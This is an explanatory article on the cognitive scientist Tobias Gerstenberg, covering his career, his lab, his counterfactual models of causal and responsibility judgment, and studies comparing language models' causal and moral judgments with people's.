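# Tobias Gerstenberg: career, research on causal judgment, and work on AI alignment

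## Education, posts, lab and collaborators

Tobias Gerstenberg is a cognitive scientist at Stanford University, where he has been an assistant professor of psychology since 2018 and leads the Causality in Cognition Lab. He studies how people decide what caused an event and how they divide credit and blame among those involved. Most of his work combines experiments with computer models that predict the participants' answers. Since 2023 he has also co-written papers on artificial intelligence. Some compare AI systems' judgments with people's, and others describe ways to train AI systems to follow written principles.

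Those papers bring a psychologist of causation into discussions of alignment, the problem of making an AI system act as people intend or value. When a self-driving car hurts someone, people ask what caused the injury and who is to blame, and a car that behaves responsibly needs some grasp of how its actions affect others. Psychologists have many theories of how people answer such questions, but often in words that a programmer cannot run. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Modeling How People Make Causal Judgments* (2021), Gerstenberg suggested that a quantitative theory, already in the form of a program, might be a little easier for computer scientists to build into an AI system. (HAI is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.)

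### Basic terms

A causal judgment is a person's answer to whether, or to what extent, one thing caused another in a particular case, such as whether a driver's speeding caused a crash. The term doesn't cover answers about general patterns, such as whether speeding causes crashes.

A counterfactual is a way things could have gone but did not. An example from Gerstenberg's research, which he and his interviewer used in 2021, shows how counterfactuals bear on causal judgments. A billiard ball, B, rolls toward an open gate, but a brick blocks its path. Ball A strikes B, which bounces off a wall and goes through the gate. People readily agree that A caused B to go through. If the brick is removed and both balls move exactly as before, only the counterfactual changes, because B would now have gone through without A. Most people then no longer think that A was the cause.

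Responsibility attribution means deciding how much credit or blame each person deserves for an outcome. People consider causation and also what each person's actions reveal about their intentions, beliefs and abilities.

A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which can answer questions and carry out instructions. Researchers can give it the same written stories and questions that psychologists give to people. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this in *MoCa*, a paper with Gerstenberg as its last author. They used "alignment" in a narrower sense than the one above, to mean agreement between a model's judgments and people's. They reported "agreement" rather than "accuracy" to avoid implying that more of it is always better. People's judgments have biases, and a model that copied all of them would not necessarily behave well.

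### Degrees and posts

Gerstenberg first studied psychology at Humboldt University Berlin, where he received a Vordiplom in 2007, according to his Stanford University faculty page, *Tobias Gerstenberg*. The Vordiplom was an intermediate qualification, taken about halfway through the old German Diplom degree. He then went to University College London (UCL) for an MSc in cognitive and decision sciences (2008) and a PhD in cognitive science (2013). David Lagnado, a psychologist at UCL, supervised him for both degrees, according to the biography in Stanford HAI's *Tobias Gerstenberg*.

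In his doctoral thesis, *Making a difference: Responsibility, causality, and counterfactuals* (2013), Gerstenberg proposed a general account of how people attribute responsibility. On this account, people simulate what would have happened if a person had acted differently, compare it with what did happen, and hold the person responsible to the extent that the action made a difference. Nearly all his work since has dealt with the themes in the thesis's subtitle.

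Under that rule alone, nobody who votes with a large majority would be responsible, since no single vote changes the result. In his thesis, Gerstenberg therefore adds a notion of distance. A person whose action changed nothing can still bear some responsibility, but the person is less responsible the more events would have had to change to make the action decisive, or "pivotal". In a 3–2 vote, each member of the majority is pivotal. In a 5–0 vote, two others would have had to switch before any one voter mattered, so each voter is less responsible. Responsibility also depends on how important a contribution looked before anyone knew the outcome, which Gerstenberg calls its criticality. He tested the account in experiments that varied the structure of group tasks and what the group members knew, expected and intended.

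After his PhD, he was a postdoctoral fellow from 2013 to 2014 and a postdoctoral associate from 2014 to 2018 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He worked in the group of Joshua Tenenbaum, who builds computational models of human thought. He joined the Stanford faculty in 2018.

He also holds a courtesy appointment in computer science, a secondary title for a professor based in another department. It appears to be recent, since a Stanford University profile covering the 2023–24 academic year lists his psychology post but not this one. He therefore probably received it after his first papers on language models. He was still an assistant professor in August 2026, according to a Stanford Law School speaker biography.

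Gerstenberg regularly taught graduate statistics for the behavioral and social sciences at Stanford in the years up to 2024. In autumn 2020 he also taught a course on what makes a good explanation, offered jointly by the philosophy and psychology departments.

### Main collaborators

Four people account for much of the thinking behind his research, and each brought something different to it.

Gerstenberg's work with Lagnado concerns responsibility and how the law treats it. Courts commonly decide factual causation with the but-for test, under which a person's action caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different without it. In *Research Statement*, an account of his own work from about 2016, Gerstenberg explains that the test fails when several causes were each enough for the outcome. Removing any one of them changes nothing, so none of them counts as a cause under the test. In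 *Causal responsibility and counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) propose a model of people's judgments that avoids this result by combining pivotality with criticality. Gerstenberg's lab still draws on law, among other disciplines.

Gerstenberg's work with Tenenbaum concerns intuitive theories and mental simulation. An intuitive theory is the everyday knowledge that lets a person predict how objects will move or guess why someone acted as they did. Mental simulation is the use of that knowledge to imagine how a scene would unfold, including a scene that never took place. The two wrote a handbook chapter on intuitive theories. CBMM's *Tobias Gerstenberg*, a publication list from MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, includes their conference papers from 2015 to 2017. One is about how people judge whether a block is holding up a tower, and another is about what people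 mean when they say that something "almost" happened. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist known for formal definitions of causation, joined them on a 2015 paper about voting.

Noah Goodman, who holds posts in psychology and computer science at Stanford, contributed probabilistic models to the collaboration. These are programs with uncertainty built in, so running one many times yields a probability rather than a yes or no. They suit causal judgment because people are often unsure what would have happened and give answers in degrees. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg set out the wider approach in a 2015 chapter, "Concepts in a Probabilistic Language of Thought", listed in the bibliography at Philosophie.ch's *Tobias Gerstenberg*. Goodman, Lagnado and Tenenbaum also co-authored the counterfactual simulation model with Gerstenberg. In this model, his best-known theory, people judge causes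 by mentally simulating what would have happened otherwise. The four were already publishing on it in 2012, before Gerstenberg moved to MIT. Goodman later worked with him on language models too.

Thomas Icard is a Stanford philosopher who works on logic and causation. His papers with Gerstenberg deal largely with explanation as a form of communication and with causal selection, the habit of picking out one of an event's many causes as "the" cause. The course syllabus *Philosophy and Psychology of Explanation* includes two of them. "Inference from Explanation" (2022), with Lara Kirfel, examines how much a listener can infer from being told that one thing happened because of another. If someone explains a fire by mentioning the oxygen in the room, a listener may infer that oxygen was not normally there. "A Communication-First Account of Explanation" (2025), with Jacqueline Harding, develops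 the theory of explanation as communication.

### The Causality in Cognition Lab

The Causality in Cognition Lab lists three guiding questions on the front page of its website: how the mind learns to represent the causal structure of the world, how causal thinking is related to counterfactual simulation, and how people hold others responsible for the outcomes of their actions. The questions build on one another, since in Gerstenberg's theory a judgment of responsibility depends partly on a causal judgment, which depends on a counterfactual.

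The Causality in Cognition Lab's long-term aim, according to its *Research and Values*, is to build a comprehensive computational model of how people assign responsibility. The lab's members regard responsibility as central to several large social problems, and they mention "ethical AI" alongside climate change as a problem of collective responsibility. *Research and Values* treats AI as one area where people need to work out who is responsible for what, and does not list building safer AI systems as an aim.

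Most projects use much the same method. The researchers first write a hypothesis about people's mental models as a computer program, which they use to predict how strongly people will agree, for example, that ball A caused the outcome in each situation. They then check how closely these predictions match participants' judgments. Most of the data come from large online experiments. The lab also runs interactive experiments in person and studies with children, and it uses eye-tracking to record where people look while they watch a scene. Eye-tracking gives evidence about how people reach their judgments. If they simulate where a ball would have gone, for example, their eyes may move along that imagined path.

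The lab has an open science policy. Its members preregister their experiments, publicly recording their plans before they collect data so that nobody can quietly change a hypothesis to fit the results. They post preprints, share their published studies' materials on GitHub, and try to use only free software such as R and Python so that others can reproduce the analyses. They have also committed to reporting their participants' gender and race.

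The Causality in Cognition Lab lists four postdocs, two graduate students of its own and a larger circle of junior researchers, visiting students and affiliates. Several people in that outer circle describe interests that concern AI:

- Aniket Vashishtha, a computer science PhD student on rotation (a trial period in a lab), wants to improve counterfactual reasoning in language models and so make them safer and more robust.
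- Puyin Li, also on rotation from computer science, evaluates and interprets the reasoning of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include language models.
- Divya Sundar, a pre-doctoral researcher, builds models of social and moral thinking with a view to better collaboration between humans and AI.
- Zhenze Zhang, a master's student, studies how people form judgments about other minds, including "intelligent systems".
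- Matthew Shinkle, a lab affiliate, compares how humans and AI systems represent the world internally, and currently works on moral judgment.

None of the lab's four postdocs or two graduate students mentions AI in their own short descriptions. Yang Xiang, who has joined as a postdoc, studies how people build intuitive theories and use them to plan and make decisions, which is close to the lab's traditional subject. Jan-Philipp Fränken, the person most involved in the lab's AI research, co-wrote several of the language-model papers as a postdoc under Gerstenberg and then left to become a research scientist at Google DeepMind in London. Two other former postdocs also took posts close to technology, Kirfel at the Center for Humans and Machines at the Max Planck Institute in Berlin and Zach Davis at Facebook Reality Labs. The lab still mainly studies human thought, and its work on AI has depended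 a good deal on which researchers were there.

### Awards and funding

Gerstenberg received the Stanton Prize of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology in 2024. The prize, which has no particular connection with AI, goes each year to a young scholar in either field who has begun to make significant contributions to interdisciplinary research and has been active in the society. It honors Harry and Betty Stanton of Bradford Books, an imprint of the MIT Press (Society for Philosophy and Psychology, *Prizes*). Earlier winners include the philosophers David Chalmers (2004) and Joshua Knobe (2009) and the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2010). Knobe's experiments on how rule-breaking affects causal judgment are among the sources for the stories in *MoCa*.

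His links with AI research at Stanford predate his papers on language models. Stanford HAI's *Prior Seed Grant Recipients* lists him on a 2019 project, "Multi-modal Inference in Brains, Minds, and Machines", with the psychologists Justin Gardner and Hyowon Gweon and the statistician Scott Linderman. In 2020 he won a second seed grant, this time as principal investigator, for "SEE: The Science and Engineering of Explanations". His collaborators were Gweon, Icard and the computer scientists Percy Liang and Jiajun Wu.

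The SEE team wanted to develop AI systems that produce and understand causal explanations as humans do, and to help people become better at explaining things themselves. In 2021, Gerstenberg gave Stanford HAI the example of a system that could analyze a video of a soccer match and pick out the events that mattered for the result, including goals and near misses. He acknowledged that nobody on the team could build one yet. The researchers were also working on causal language. Their existing model covered only the word "cause", but people would say that a goalkeeper who makes many saves "contributed" to a win and would hesitate to say that he caused it.

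Nie and colleagues also acknowledge partial support from HAI for *MoCa*, through a seed grant and a Hoffman-Yee grant. The Hoffman-Yee program, which began in 2020 with philanthropic funding, supports larger and more ambitious projects. In one round, HAI divided $2.75 million among six teams, each of which could compete for up to $2 million more over the following two years. The acknowledgment gives no project titles, so it is unclear whether the seed grant is the one for SEE. Gerstenberg was the only one of the paper's six authors from the psychology department, and four of the others were computer scientists.

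## Experiments on how people judge causes and assign responsibility

### Responsibility in groups

The rule that Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested in London came from computer science. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) wanted to make causation a matter of degree. They set a person's responsibility for an outcome at 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that person's act. Someone whose act was not a cause has a responsibility of 0.

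When a committee of eleven chooses between two candidates by a 6–5 vote, each of the six winning voters is already decisive, so N is 0 and each scores 1/(0 + 1) = 1. In an 11–0 vote, five other members would have to switch before any one voter became decisive, because the rest of the committee would then be tied at 5–5. N is therefore 5, and each voter scores 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6.

The scores need not add up to 1. Each of the six winning voters in the close vote is fully responsible, much as a court does not shorten a murderer's sentence because he had accomplices. Chockler and Halpern deliberately left out intentions, so the score measures a person's causal role, not moral guilt.

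Gerstenberg and Lagnado first tested the rule with a game about counting triangles. Each participant joined a team with three hypothetical players, and every player estimated, under time pressure, how many triangles a complicated figure contained. In one version the team won if anybody got the exact number, and in another it lost if anybody was off by more than two. Participants then rated each player's responsibility for the result. Lagnado and colleagues report that the ratings fell as N rose, and that the rule explained them better than a simple test of whether the player had made a difference. But participants also blamed a player off by four more than a player off by three, even though either error was enough to lose the game.

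*Finding fault* (Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2012) used team tasks to test a simpler explanation that would fit much of this, namely that people divide a fixed amount of blame among everyone who failed. In one task, players C and D both had to succeed, along with at least one of A and B. Suppose that A fails and only one teammate succeeds. If that teammate is C, only D's result would have to change for A's failure to become decisive, so A scores 1/2. If it is B, three results would have to change (B would have to fail, and C and D would have to succeed), so A scores 1/4. Participants blamed A more when C had succeeded, even though three players failed in either case and an equal division of blame would give A the same share.

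Participants also blamed C and D more than A and B when all four players failed, which the rule does not predict because it gives each player 1/3. Zultan and colleagues suggested that people are sensitive to the number of ways a player could have become decisive. A has one (C and D succeed), and C has two (D succeeds, along with either A or B).

Lagnado and colleagues went on to explain such results by criticality, meaning how important a contribution seems beforehand. They asked 40 people online to rate one player's responsibility in teams of different sizes and structures. One comparison involved teams of four in which everybody failed. Under the rule, each player scores 1 if the team needed only one success, because each failure was decisive, but only 1/4 if it needed four. Participants instead held the player more responsible when the team had needed all four.

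Players were still held more responsible the closer they were to being decisive. Within a single task structure, the mean rating was 48 out of 100 for a player two changes away from being decisive, 58 for a player one change away, and 82 or more for decisive players. The counting rule's predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.77 (1 would be a perfect match), and those of a model that added criticality correlated at 0.90.

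The games in these experiments revealed little about the players' character. *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions* (Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) added character by using stories about votes in political committees. The paper opens with the example of Christopher Suprun, a Republican elector from Texas who refused to vote for Donald Trump in 2016. If Trump had lost narrowly, Republicans would presumably have blamed Suprun more than a Democratic elector who voted the same way, because nobody expected Suprun to vote that way. Langenhoff and colleagues asked participants how surprising each committee member's vote was and how important it was for the result. The answers predicted how responsible other participants held that member. Importance mattered more when participants judged responsibility, while surprise mattered more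 when they judged whether the vote was wrong.

### The counterfactual simulation model

Counting changes requires a unit. In voting, the unit is a single vote. In the triangle game, the unit is less clear. If a teammate was off by five and the limit was two, correcting this could count as changing one player or three points. Collisions between objects are harder still, because there is no obvious list of things to change.

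Gerstenberg, Goodman and colleagues (2021), in *A counterfactual simulation model of causal judgments for physical events*, work with a probability instead. They assume that people have something like a video game's physics engine in their heads, good enough to replay a scene but not perfectly reliable. To judge whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate, the model takes four steps:

1. It records what happened: A hit B, and B went through.
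2. It removes A and leaves the rest of the scene alone.
3. It runs the scene again many times without A. From the moment when the balls would have collided, it adds small random changes to B's direction, which stand for a person's uncertainty.
4. It compares the outcomes. The share of runs in which B misses the gate is the probability that A made the difference.

In the scene with a brick across B's original path, B might miss the gate in 970 of 1,000 runs without A (all counts here are invented). The model would then give A a score of 0.97. Without the brick, B might miss in only 50 runs, and A's score would be 0.05. If B had been heading for the edge of the gate, it might miss in 480 runs, and A's score would be 0.48.

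This comparison gives what Gerstenberg and colleagues call whether-causation. Like the but-for test, it fails when several causes were each enough to produce the outcome. Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore define three more aspects of causation. In the formulas, C is the candidate cause, S is what actually happened, e is the outcome and e′ is the outcome in the simulation. Δe is the outcome in full detail, including exactly where and when it happened.

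- Whether-causation asks if the outcome would have been different without the cause: W(C → e) = P(e′ ≠ e | S, remove(C)).
- How-causation asks if a slight shift in the cause's starting position would have altered the details: H(C → Δe) = P(Δe′ ≠ Δe | S, change(C)). The answer is simply yes or no.
- Sufficient-causation repeats the whether test after removing all the other candidate causes: W(C → e | remove(others)).
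- Robust-causation repeats the whether test after slightly shifting the other candidates: W(C → e | change(others)).

The model adds these up as a weighted sum. Before that, it checks whether removing C would have changed the outcome in any detail at all, which gives a probability D:

Causal responsibility = α + D × (β₁ × whether + β₂ × how + β₃ × sufficient + β₄ × robust)

If D is 0, the object was not a cause and the four aspects are left out of the calculation. The theory does not specify the weights (β) or the baseline (α), so the researchers estimate them from participants' ratings. The weights can differ from person to person.

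### Collision experiments

In a preliminary study with 18 clips, one group of 41 people judged whether B would have gone through the gate without A. Another 41 judged whether A had caused B to go through or prevented it. The two groups' average answers correlated at 0.96. But every collision looked different, so people might have been responding to some visible feature of the collisions.

Gerstenberg and colleagues therefore made pairs of clips with identical motions. In some pairs, only the brick's position differed. In others, the only difference was whether a teleport that could have carried B to the gate was on. Each of the 82 participants answered both kinds of question about 18 clips. Moving the brick out of B's way or switching on the teleport sharply lowered their ratings of A as a cause.

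This is a serious problem for theories that reduce causation to transmitted force. The main example is the psychologist Phillip Wolff's force dynamics model. In this model, "caused" is the right word when one thing's force pushes another toward an end it was not already heading for, as when fans blow a toy boat off course and into a buoy. The forces are the same in both clips of a pair, so a model built only on forces must predict the same judgment for both. Wolff and colleagues later added a "virtual force", one that would have existed if things had been different, to deal with omissions. They still held that counterfactuals are unnecessary in simple cases, which include the brick clips.

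Causal and counterfactual judgments correlated at 0.99 among people who answered the counterfactual questions first, and at 0.92 among people who judged causes first. The first group had also seen, after each counterfactual answer, what B would have done without A. The lower correlation, which is still high, is therefore the better guide to what people do without prompting.

A further experiment used two candidate causes and a target ball, E. Here the separate aspects come apart, as they do in these five scenes:

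| Scene | Ball | Whether | How | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: one ball knocks a second ball into E | First ball | yes | yes | yes |
| Chain | Middle ball | no | yes | no |
| Double prevention: one ball clears away another that would have stopped E | Ball that clears the way | yes | no | no |
| Joint causation: two balls hit E together, and E needs both | Either ball | yes | yes | no |
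| Overdetermination: two balls hit E together, and one would have been enough | Either ball | no | yes | yes |
| Preemption: one ball knocks E in just before another would have | Ball that gets there first | no | yes | yes |

Forty-one participants rated the responsibility of both balls in 32 clips, and 80 others answered the counterfactual questions. Whether-causation alone predicted the responsibility ratings poorly, with a correlation of 0.61. Adding how-causation raised the correlation to 0.82, and adding sufficient-causation raised it to 0.87. A rival model based on ten visible features, such as speed and contact, reached 0.77. Its strongest feature by far was the transfer of force, which in these clips is the same as how-causation. Force theorists were therefore right that people care about the physical process, even though that process cannot explain people's judgments of the brick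 clips.

The experiment did not test robust-causation separately because it overlapped almost entirely with whether-causation in these clips. Participants also disagreed a good deal, which the averages do not show. For a typical individual, the correlation with the best version of the model was 0.64. In the double-prevention scene, some participants rated the ball that cleared the way near zero and others rated it highly, as one would expect if some people care mainly about how-causation and others about whether-causation.

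The model does not yet explain judgments about preemption, in which one ball knocks E in before a second ball can. Almost everybody gave the first ball close to the maximum rating and the late ball zero, but the model rates the first ball too low because E would have gone in without it. If people left everything that made no difference out of their mental picture, the late ball would disappear, but so would the brick, and the model could no longer explain the central result of the earlier experiment. Gerstenberg and colleagues suggest that people may leave out only backup causes and keep potential obstacles. They acknowledge that the model is still incomplete.

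### Eye movements and the prediction objection

Matching answers do not prove that people simulate anything while they judge a cause, so Gerstenberg, Peterson and colleagues sought more direct evidence in *Eye-tracking causality* (2017) by recording where people looked. They recruited 40 participants at MIT and analyzed 30, keeping the ten with the most complete recordings for each of three questions. Everybody watched the same 18 clips. One group judged what would have happened without A. Another judged whether A caused or prevented the outcome, with no counterfactual wording in the instructions. The third judged only how clearly B had gone in or missed.

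Gerstenberg (2024) reports the main result in *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition*. In the counterfactual and causal groups, about a quarter of the rapid eye movements before the collision ended near the path that B would have taken without A, compared with 8 percent in the group that judged only the outcome. Each group had only ten people, but the difference is large. Nobody had told the causal group to imagine anything.

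The timing allows another explanation, though. Before the collision, a person could predict where B would go without A, remember the prediction, and later compare it with what happens. Because the collision has not happened yet, this prediction is a hypothetical about what would happen, and the person never needs a counterfactual about what would have happened.

Gerstenberg replied with two experiments in 2022. He put a block in front of the gate, and in some clips the block moved. People's predictions about what would happen to B without A (hypothetical judgments) could therefore differ from their judgments after seeing what the block did (counterfactual judgments). Their causal judgments closely followed the counterfactual judgments, and the hypothetical ones did not predict them. This rules out the idea that people rely on an unrevised prediction. It is harder to rule out that they predict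 early and then correct for the block, which would give the same answers without replaying the whole scene.

Researchers also disagree about the simplest cases. When one ball strikes a stationary ball, people seem to see the causation immediately, with no sense of having imagined an alternative. Gerstenberg and Goodman's team suggest that the simulation may be very short in this case, since the viewer has already seen the second ball stay still before it was hit.

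### Towers, omissions and causal language

*Mental Jenga* (Zhou, Smith and colleagues, 2023) applies the model to physical support, where nothing moves. One group of people looks at a pile of blocks on a table and says how responsible one block is for the others staying on the table. Another group says how many blocks would fall if that block were removed. The more blocks the second group expects to fall, the more responsible the first group judges the block to be. Models based on visible features, such as the height of the tower, predicted the responsibility judgments less well.

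To test whether B went through the gate "because A didn't hit it", the model adds the missing collision and simulates what would have happened. It does this because an omission leaves no event to remove and no force to trace. If B would probably have missed the gate had A hit it, A's failure to hit B counts as a cause. Gerstenberg reports that people's judgments fit this account.

In a 2025 *Psychological Review* paper, Ari Beller and Gerstenberg used the same aspects to explain how people choose between causal verbs. In their model, "caused" requires both whether-causation and how-causation, "enabled" requires only whether-causation, and "affected" requires at least one of the two. If A knocks an obstacle out of E's path, A enabled E to go through. If A speeds up a ball that was going in anyway, A affected the outcome.

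The definitions overlap, since anything that caused an outcome also affected it. The model therefore also assumes that, in conversation, a listener who hears the weaker word ("affected") infers that the stronger one ("caused") did not fit. It predicted which expressions people chose to describe a video clip and what they inferred about an event from an expression.

Children learn to reason about counterfactuals late. Early studies seemed to find the ability in two-year-olds, but other kinds of reasoning could produce the same correct answers. In a stricter test, children consider two events that were each enough for an outcome and say what would have happened without one of them. They get this right by six or seven. Younger children may struggle partly because the wording "What would have happened if" is hard to follow. Gerstenberg wants tests that require counterfactual thinking without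 using counterfactual language.

### Helping and hindering

The work on social situations applies the simulation model to responsibility. In a simple computer-drawn maze, a red agent tries to reach a star before time runs out. Only a blue agent, which wants either to help or to hinder, can move the blocks in the way. The model simulates the red agent's attempt without the blue agent, and separately infers from the blue agent's moves whether that agent meant to help or hinder.

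Participants' judgments depended on both the blue agent's effect on the outcome and its intention, and intention mattered more than effort. In two clips, the agents made exactly the same moves and the blue agent pulled a block aside, but participants gave it much less credit when the red agent would have got through another opening anyway. In another clip, the red agent would have failed regardless, but participants still held the blue agent responsible because it had tried to get in the way.

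The relevant counterfactual is often unclear when the cause is a person rather than a billiard ball. An observer could imagine the blue agent absent, with a different intention, or replaced by someone else. The law also uses more than one comparison. Besides the but-for test, it has the reasonable person test, which compares the defendant's conduct with what a sensible person would have done in the same position. Gerstenberg lists the choice between such comparisons among the open questions for his theory.

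## Experiments on language models

Gerstenberg's main papers on language models all have other researchers as first authors. Some compare models with people, and two describe attempts to teach a model a social norm or a written principle. His role ranges from joint contact author on a paper with six authors to one of more than fifty authors on another.

### Causal and moral stories

For MoCa, Allen Nie and colleagues took 144 stories about causation and 62 about moral dilemmas from 24 psychology papers, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people online. Gerstenberg was the last author and shared the role of contact author with Nie, the first author. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can carry only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too. The horse breaks under their combined weight, but people tend to agree that Billy caused it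 to break.

The original researchers wrote these stories to vary one or a few factors at a time. Two specialists marked the factors in each story. The six causal factors include whether someone broke a rule and whether they acted or failed to act. The five moral factors include whether the harm was avoidable and whether the person used physical force.

To score agreement, Nie and colleagues labeled each story "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise. GPT-4 scored highest of the models tested, all from 2023 or earlier. It agreed with people on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones.

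The scoring makes these figures hard to interpret. People were divided on 29 of the 62 moral stories, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8% and beaten GPT-4. A second measure excludes the ambiguous stories and gives the chance that a model rates a "yes" story closer to yes than a "no" story, where guessing would score 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the moral stories and 0.61 on the causal ones, so where people agreed, it followed their moral verdicts fairly well but their causal verdicts only weakly.

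To find out which factors mattered, Nie and colleagues used the average marginal component effect, which is the average "yes" rate in stories that have a factor minus the average rate in stories that don't. In an invented example, if people's "yes" rate averages 70 percent in stories with an abnormal event and 40 percent in stories with a normal one, the effect is 0.30. If a model's probabilities of "yes" average 0.55 and 0.50 for the same stories, its effect is 0.05, so abnormality hardly matters to its answers.

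In the real data, abnormality had an effect of about 0.25 on people's answers. This measure is imperfect because the stories come from different papers, and those with abnormal events may differ from the rest in other ways. But people and models answered questions about the same stories, so comparing them is still informative.

The models' weights often differed from people's:

- People tend to pick out an event that broke a rule as the cause, more than one that was merely unusual. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1 leaned the same way, while ChatGPT and its close relative text-davinci-003 leaned strongly the other way.
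- People usually find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a necessary means to an end. No model showed a clear preference.
- People were readier to accept a harmful act when the person acting also saved their own life. GPT-4 and ChatGPT were readier to accept it when only others benefited. Nie and colleagues do not count this as a fault, because a machine has no life to save and people may well want it to put others first.

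A model could also disagree with people because it misread a story. For each task, Nie and colleagues therefore asked four models to explain ten answers that differed from people's. A small model, text-curie-001, got the facts wrong in eight of its ten causal stories, while GPT-4 made no such errors. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that GPT-4 understood the stories and weighed them differently from people.

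In the list of contributions that opens the paper, Nie and colleagues credit larger models and training on human feedback with better agreement, but their results only partly support the point about feedback. The closest comparison is between two versions of GPT-3.5. OpenAI tuned the earlier one on human-written instructions and the later one with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for the kind of answers people prefer. Agreement rose from 37.8% to 41.3% on the causal stories, well within the margin of error, but fell from 32.3% to 20.2% on the moral ones. Nie and colleagues acknowledge the mixed result in the body of the paper.

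### Credit and blame in teams

MoCa could show that a model weighted factors differently from people, but not what rule would produce the model's answers. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions* (Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) tested seven candidate rules. Yang Xiang and Eric Bigelow, both then at Harvard, are equal first authors, and Gerstenberg is third of five. The task, the human data and the rules came from earlier work by Xiang and others that did not involve Gerstenberg.

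In the task, two contestants on an imaginary game show try to lift a box together. Each has a strength from 1 to 10 and an effort level from 0 to 100 percent. A contestant's force is strength times effort, and the lift succeeds if the two forces add up to at least the weight of the box. The task is to rate, from 0 to 10, how much credit or blame each contestant deserves.

In an invented example, A has a strength of 4 and makes a 75% effort, while B has a strength of 10 and makes a 30% effort. Each produces a force of 3, so they fail to lift the box, which weighs 8. Some of the rules use the probability that the lift would have succeeded if a contestant had tried harder, assuming that every higher level of effort was equally likely. For A the probability is 0, because A would have needed a force of 5, which is beyond A's strength. B would have needed an effort of at least 50%. Of the 70 whole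 percentages from 31 to 100, 51 are high enough, so the probability for B is 0.73.

The seven rules then assign blame as follows, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Rule | What raises a contestant's blame | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Producing little force | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Strength | Being strong | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Effort | Making little effort | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Own counterfactual | Being able to save the lift by trying harder | 0.00 | 0.73 |
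| Partner's counterfactual | Having a partner who could not have saved it | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Both counterfactuals | Average of the two counterfactual rules above | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Ensemble | Average of effort and both counterfactuals | 0.19 | 0.78 |

After a successful lift, the force and effort rules give more credit for more force or effort, while under the counterfactual rules credit depends on whether the lift would have failed with less effort.

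Xiang and colleagues gave 55 such scenarios to GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4. The two contestants in each scenario had the same strength, effort or force, which helps to tell the rules apart. When the forces were equal, as in the example, the models gave both contestants similar scores, while people gave more credit to the weaker contestant who tried harder and more blame to the stronger one who held back. When the efforts were equal, people treated the contestants alike, but the models favored the one who produced more force.

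The ensemble rule fitted people's judgments best, with correlations of 0.92 for failures and 0.90 for successes. The force rule best fitted the language models' judgments across the two outcomes combined. GPT-4's answers correlated with it at 0.71 for failures and 0.82 for successes. In a second experiment, the models gave bonuses instead of credit and blame. The force rule again fitted them best, while effort alone almost perfectly predicted the bonuses that people gave (0.98 and 0.97).

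The models' answers thus resemble the predictions of theories that reduce causation to transmitted force, although the brick clips were evidence against those theories as accounts of human judgment. Xiang and colleagues offer several possible reasons why the models differ from people. People may value effort because it shows that someone is willing to cooperate, and text from the internet may emphasize results more. The models may also be poor at working out what a contestant could have done, or may not treat it as relevant. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Xiang and colleagues suggest testing whether a model gives effort more weight when told that the contestants will keep working together.

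*Actual or counterfactual?* (Bigelow, Xiang et al., 2025), a workshop paper by the same five authors, extended the responsibility test to ten models from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba. The force rule was the best fit for seven of them, all except GPT-3.5 and Alibaba's two Qwen models.

In the larger study, the models' answers matched the force rule more consistently for successes than for failures. For successes, every model's answers correlated with the rule at between 0.58 and 0.90. For failures, the correlations ranged from 0.73 down to −0.78. The smaller Qwen model, which assigned more blame to contestants who had produced more force, had the lowest correlation. A company's larger models generally came closer than its smaller ones to people's judgments of failure, though the force rule still usually fitted these models better than the ensemble rule did.

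*Actual or counterfactual?* suggests that language models may be worse at reasoning about how a failure could have become a success than about the reverse. The correlations are also consistent with a simpler explanation for the weakest models, which may have always given the bigger contributor the higher number, whether the question was about credit or blame. Their answers would then seem sensible after a success but unreasonable after a failure.

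Successes are also a poor test of which rule a model follows. GPT-4's credit judgments correlated with the force rule at 0.82 and with the ensemble rule at 0.79; for Meta's largest model, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.82, respectively. The evidence that models rely on force therefore comes mostly from blame judgments and from the scenarios with equal force or equal effort.

### Comparisons with newer models

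The newest model in the box-lifting studies came out in 2024. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models released up to April 2026 on 258 experiments from 100 papers, including experiments on causal and moral judgment. Gerstenberg is third from last in the long author list. More than 30 laboratories contributed experiments, which the researchers converted into a common format to give people and models the same instructions and response options.

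Wu and colleagues scored models mainly by R², the square of the correlation between a model's average answers and people's, and averaged this score over experiments. The best scores were 0.59 for experiments in text, 0.58 for those with images and 0.43 for those with video. For comparison, they estimated how well one group of people predicts another and got values between 0.92 and 0.95. Larger models did better. Among models with downloadable weights, newer ones were not clearly better on text or images after accounting for size.

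Wu and colleagues repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants to check whether the low scores merely reflected unreliable human data. The new averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better performance on the tasks also did not seem to explain why the models differed from people. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people averaged 0.79 and Gemini 0.73, which is not a significant difference.

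Gemini did worst on physical reasoning, the subject of Gerstenberg's collision and tower experiments, with an average R² of 0.24 on video. Models' answers also varied less from run to run than people's answers varied from person to person. Claude Opus showed about 10% of the variation found among people. A model can therefore match the average person fairly well but give little idea of how much people disagree, as they did on many of MoCa's moral stories.

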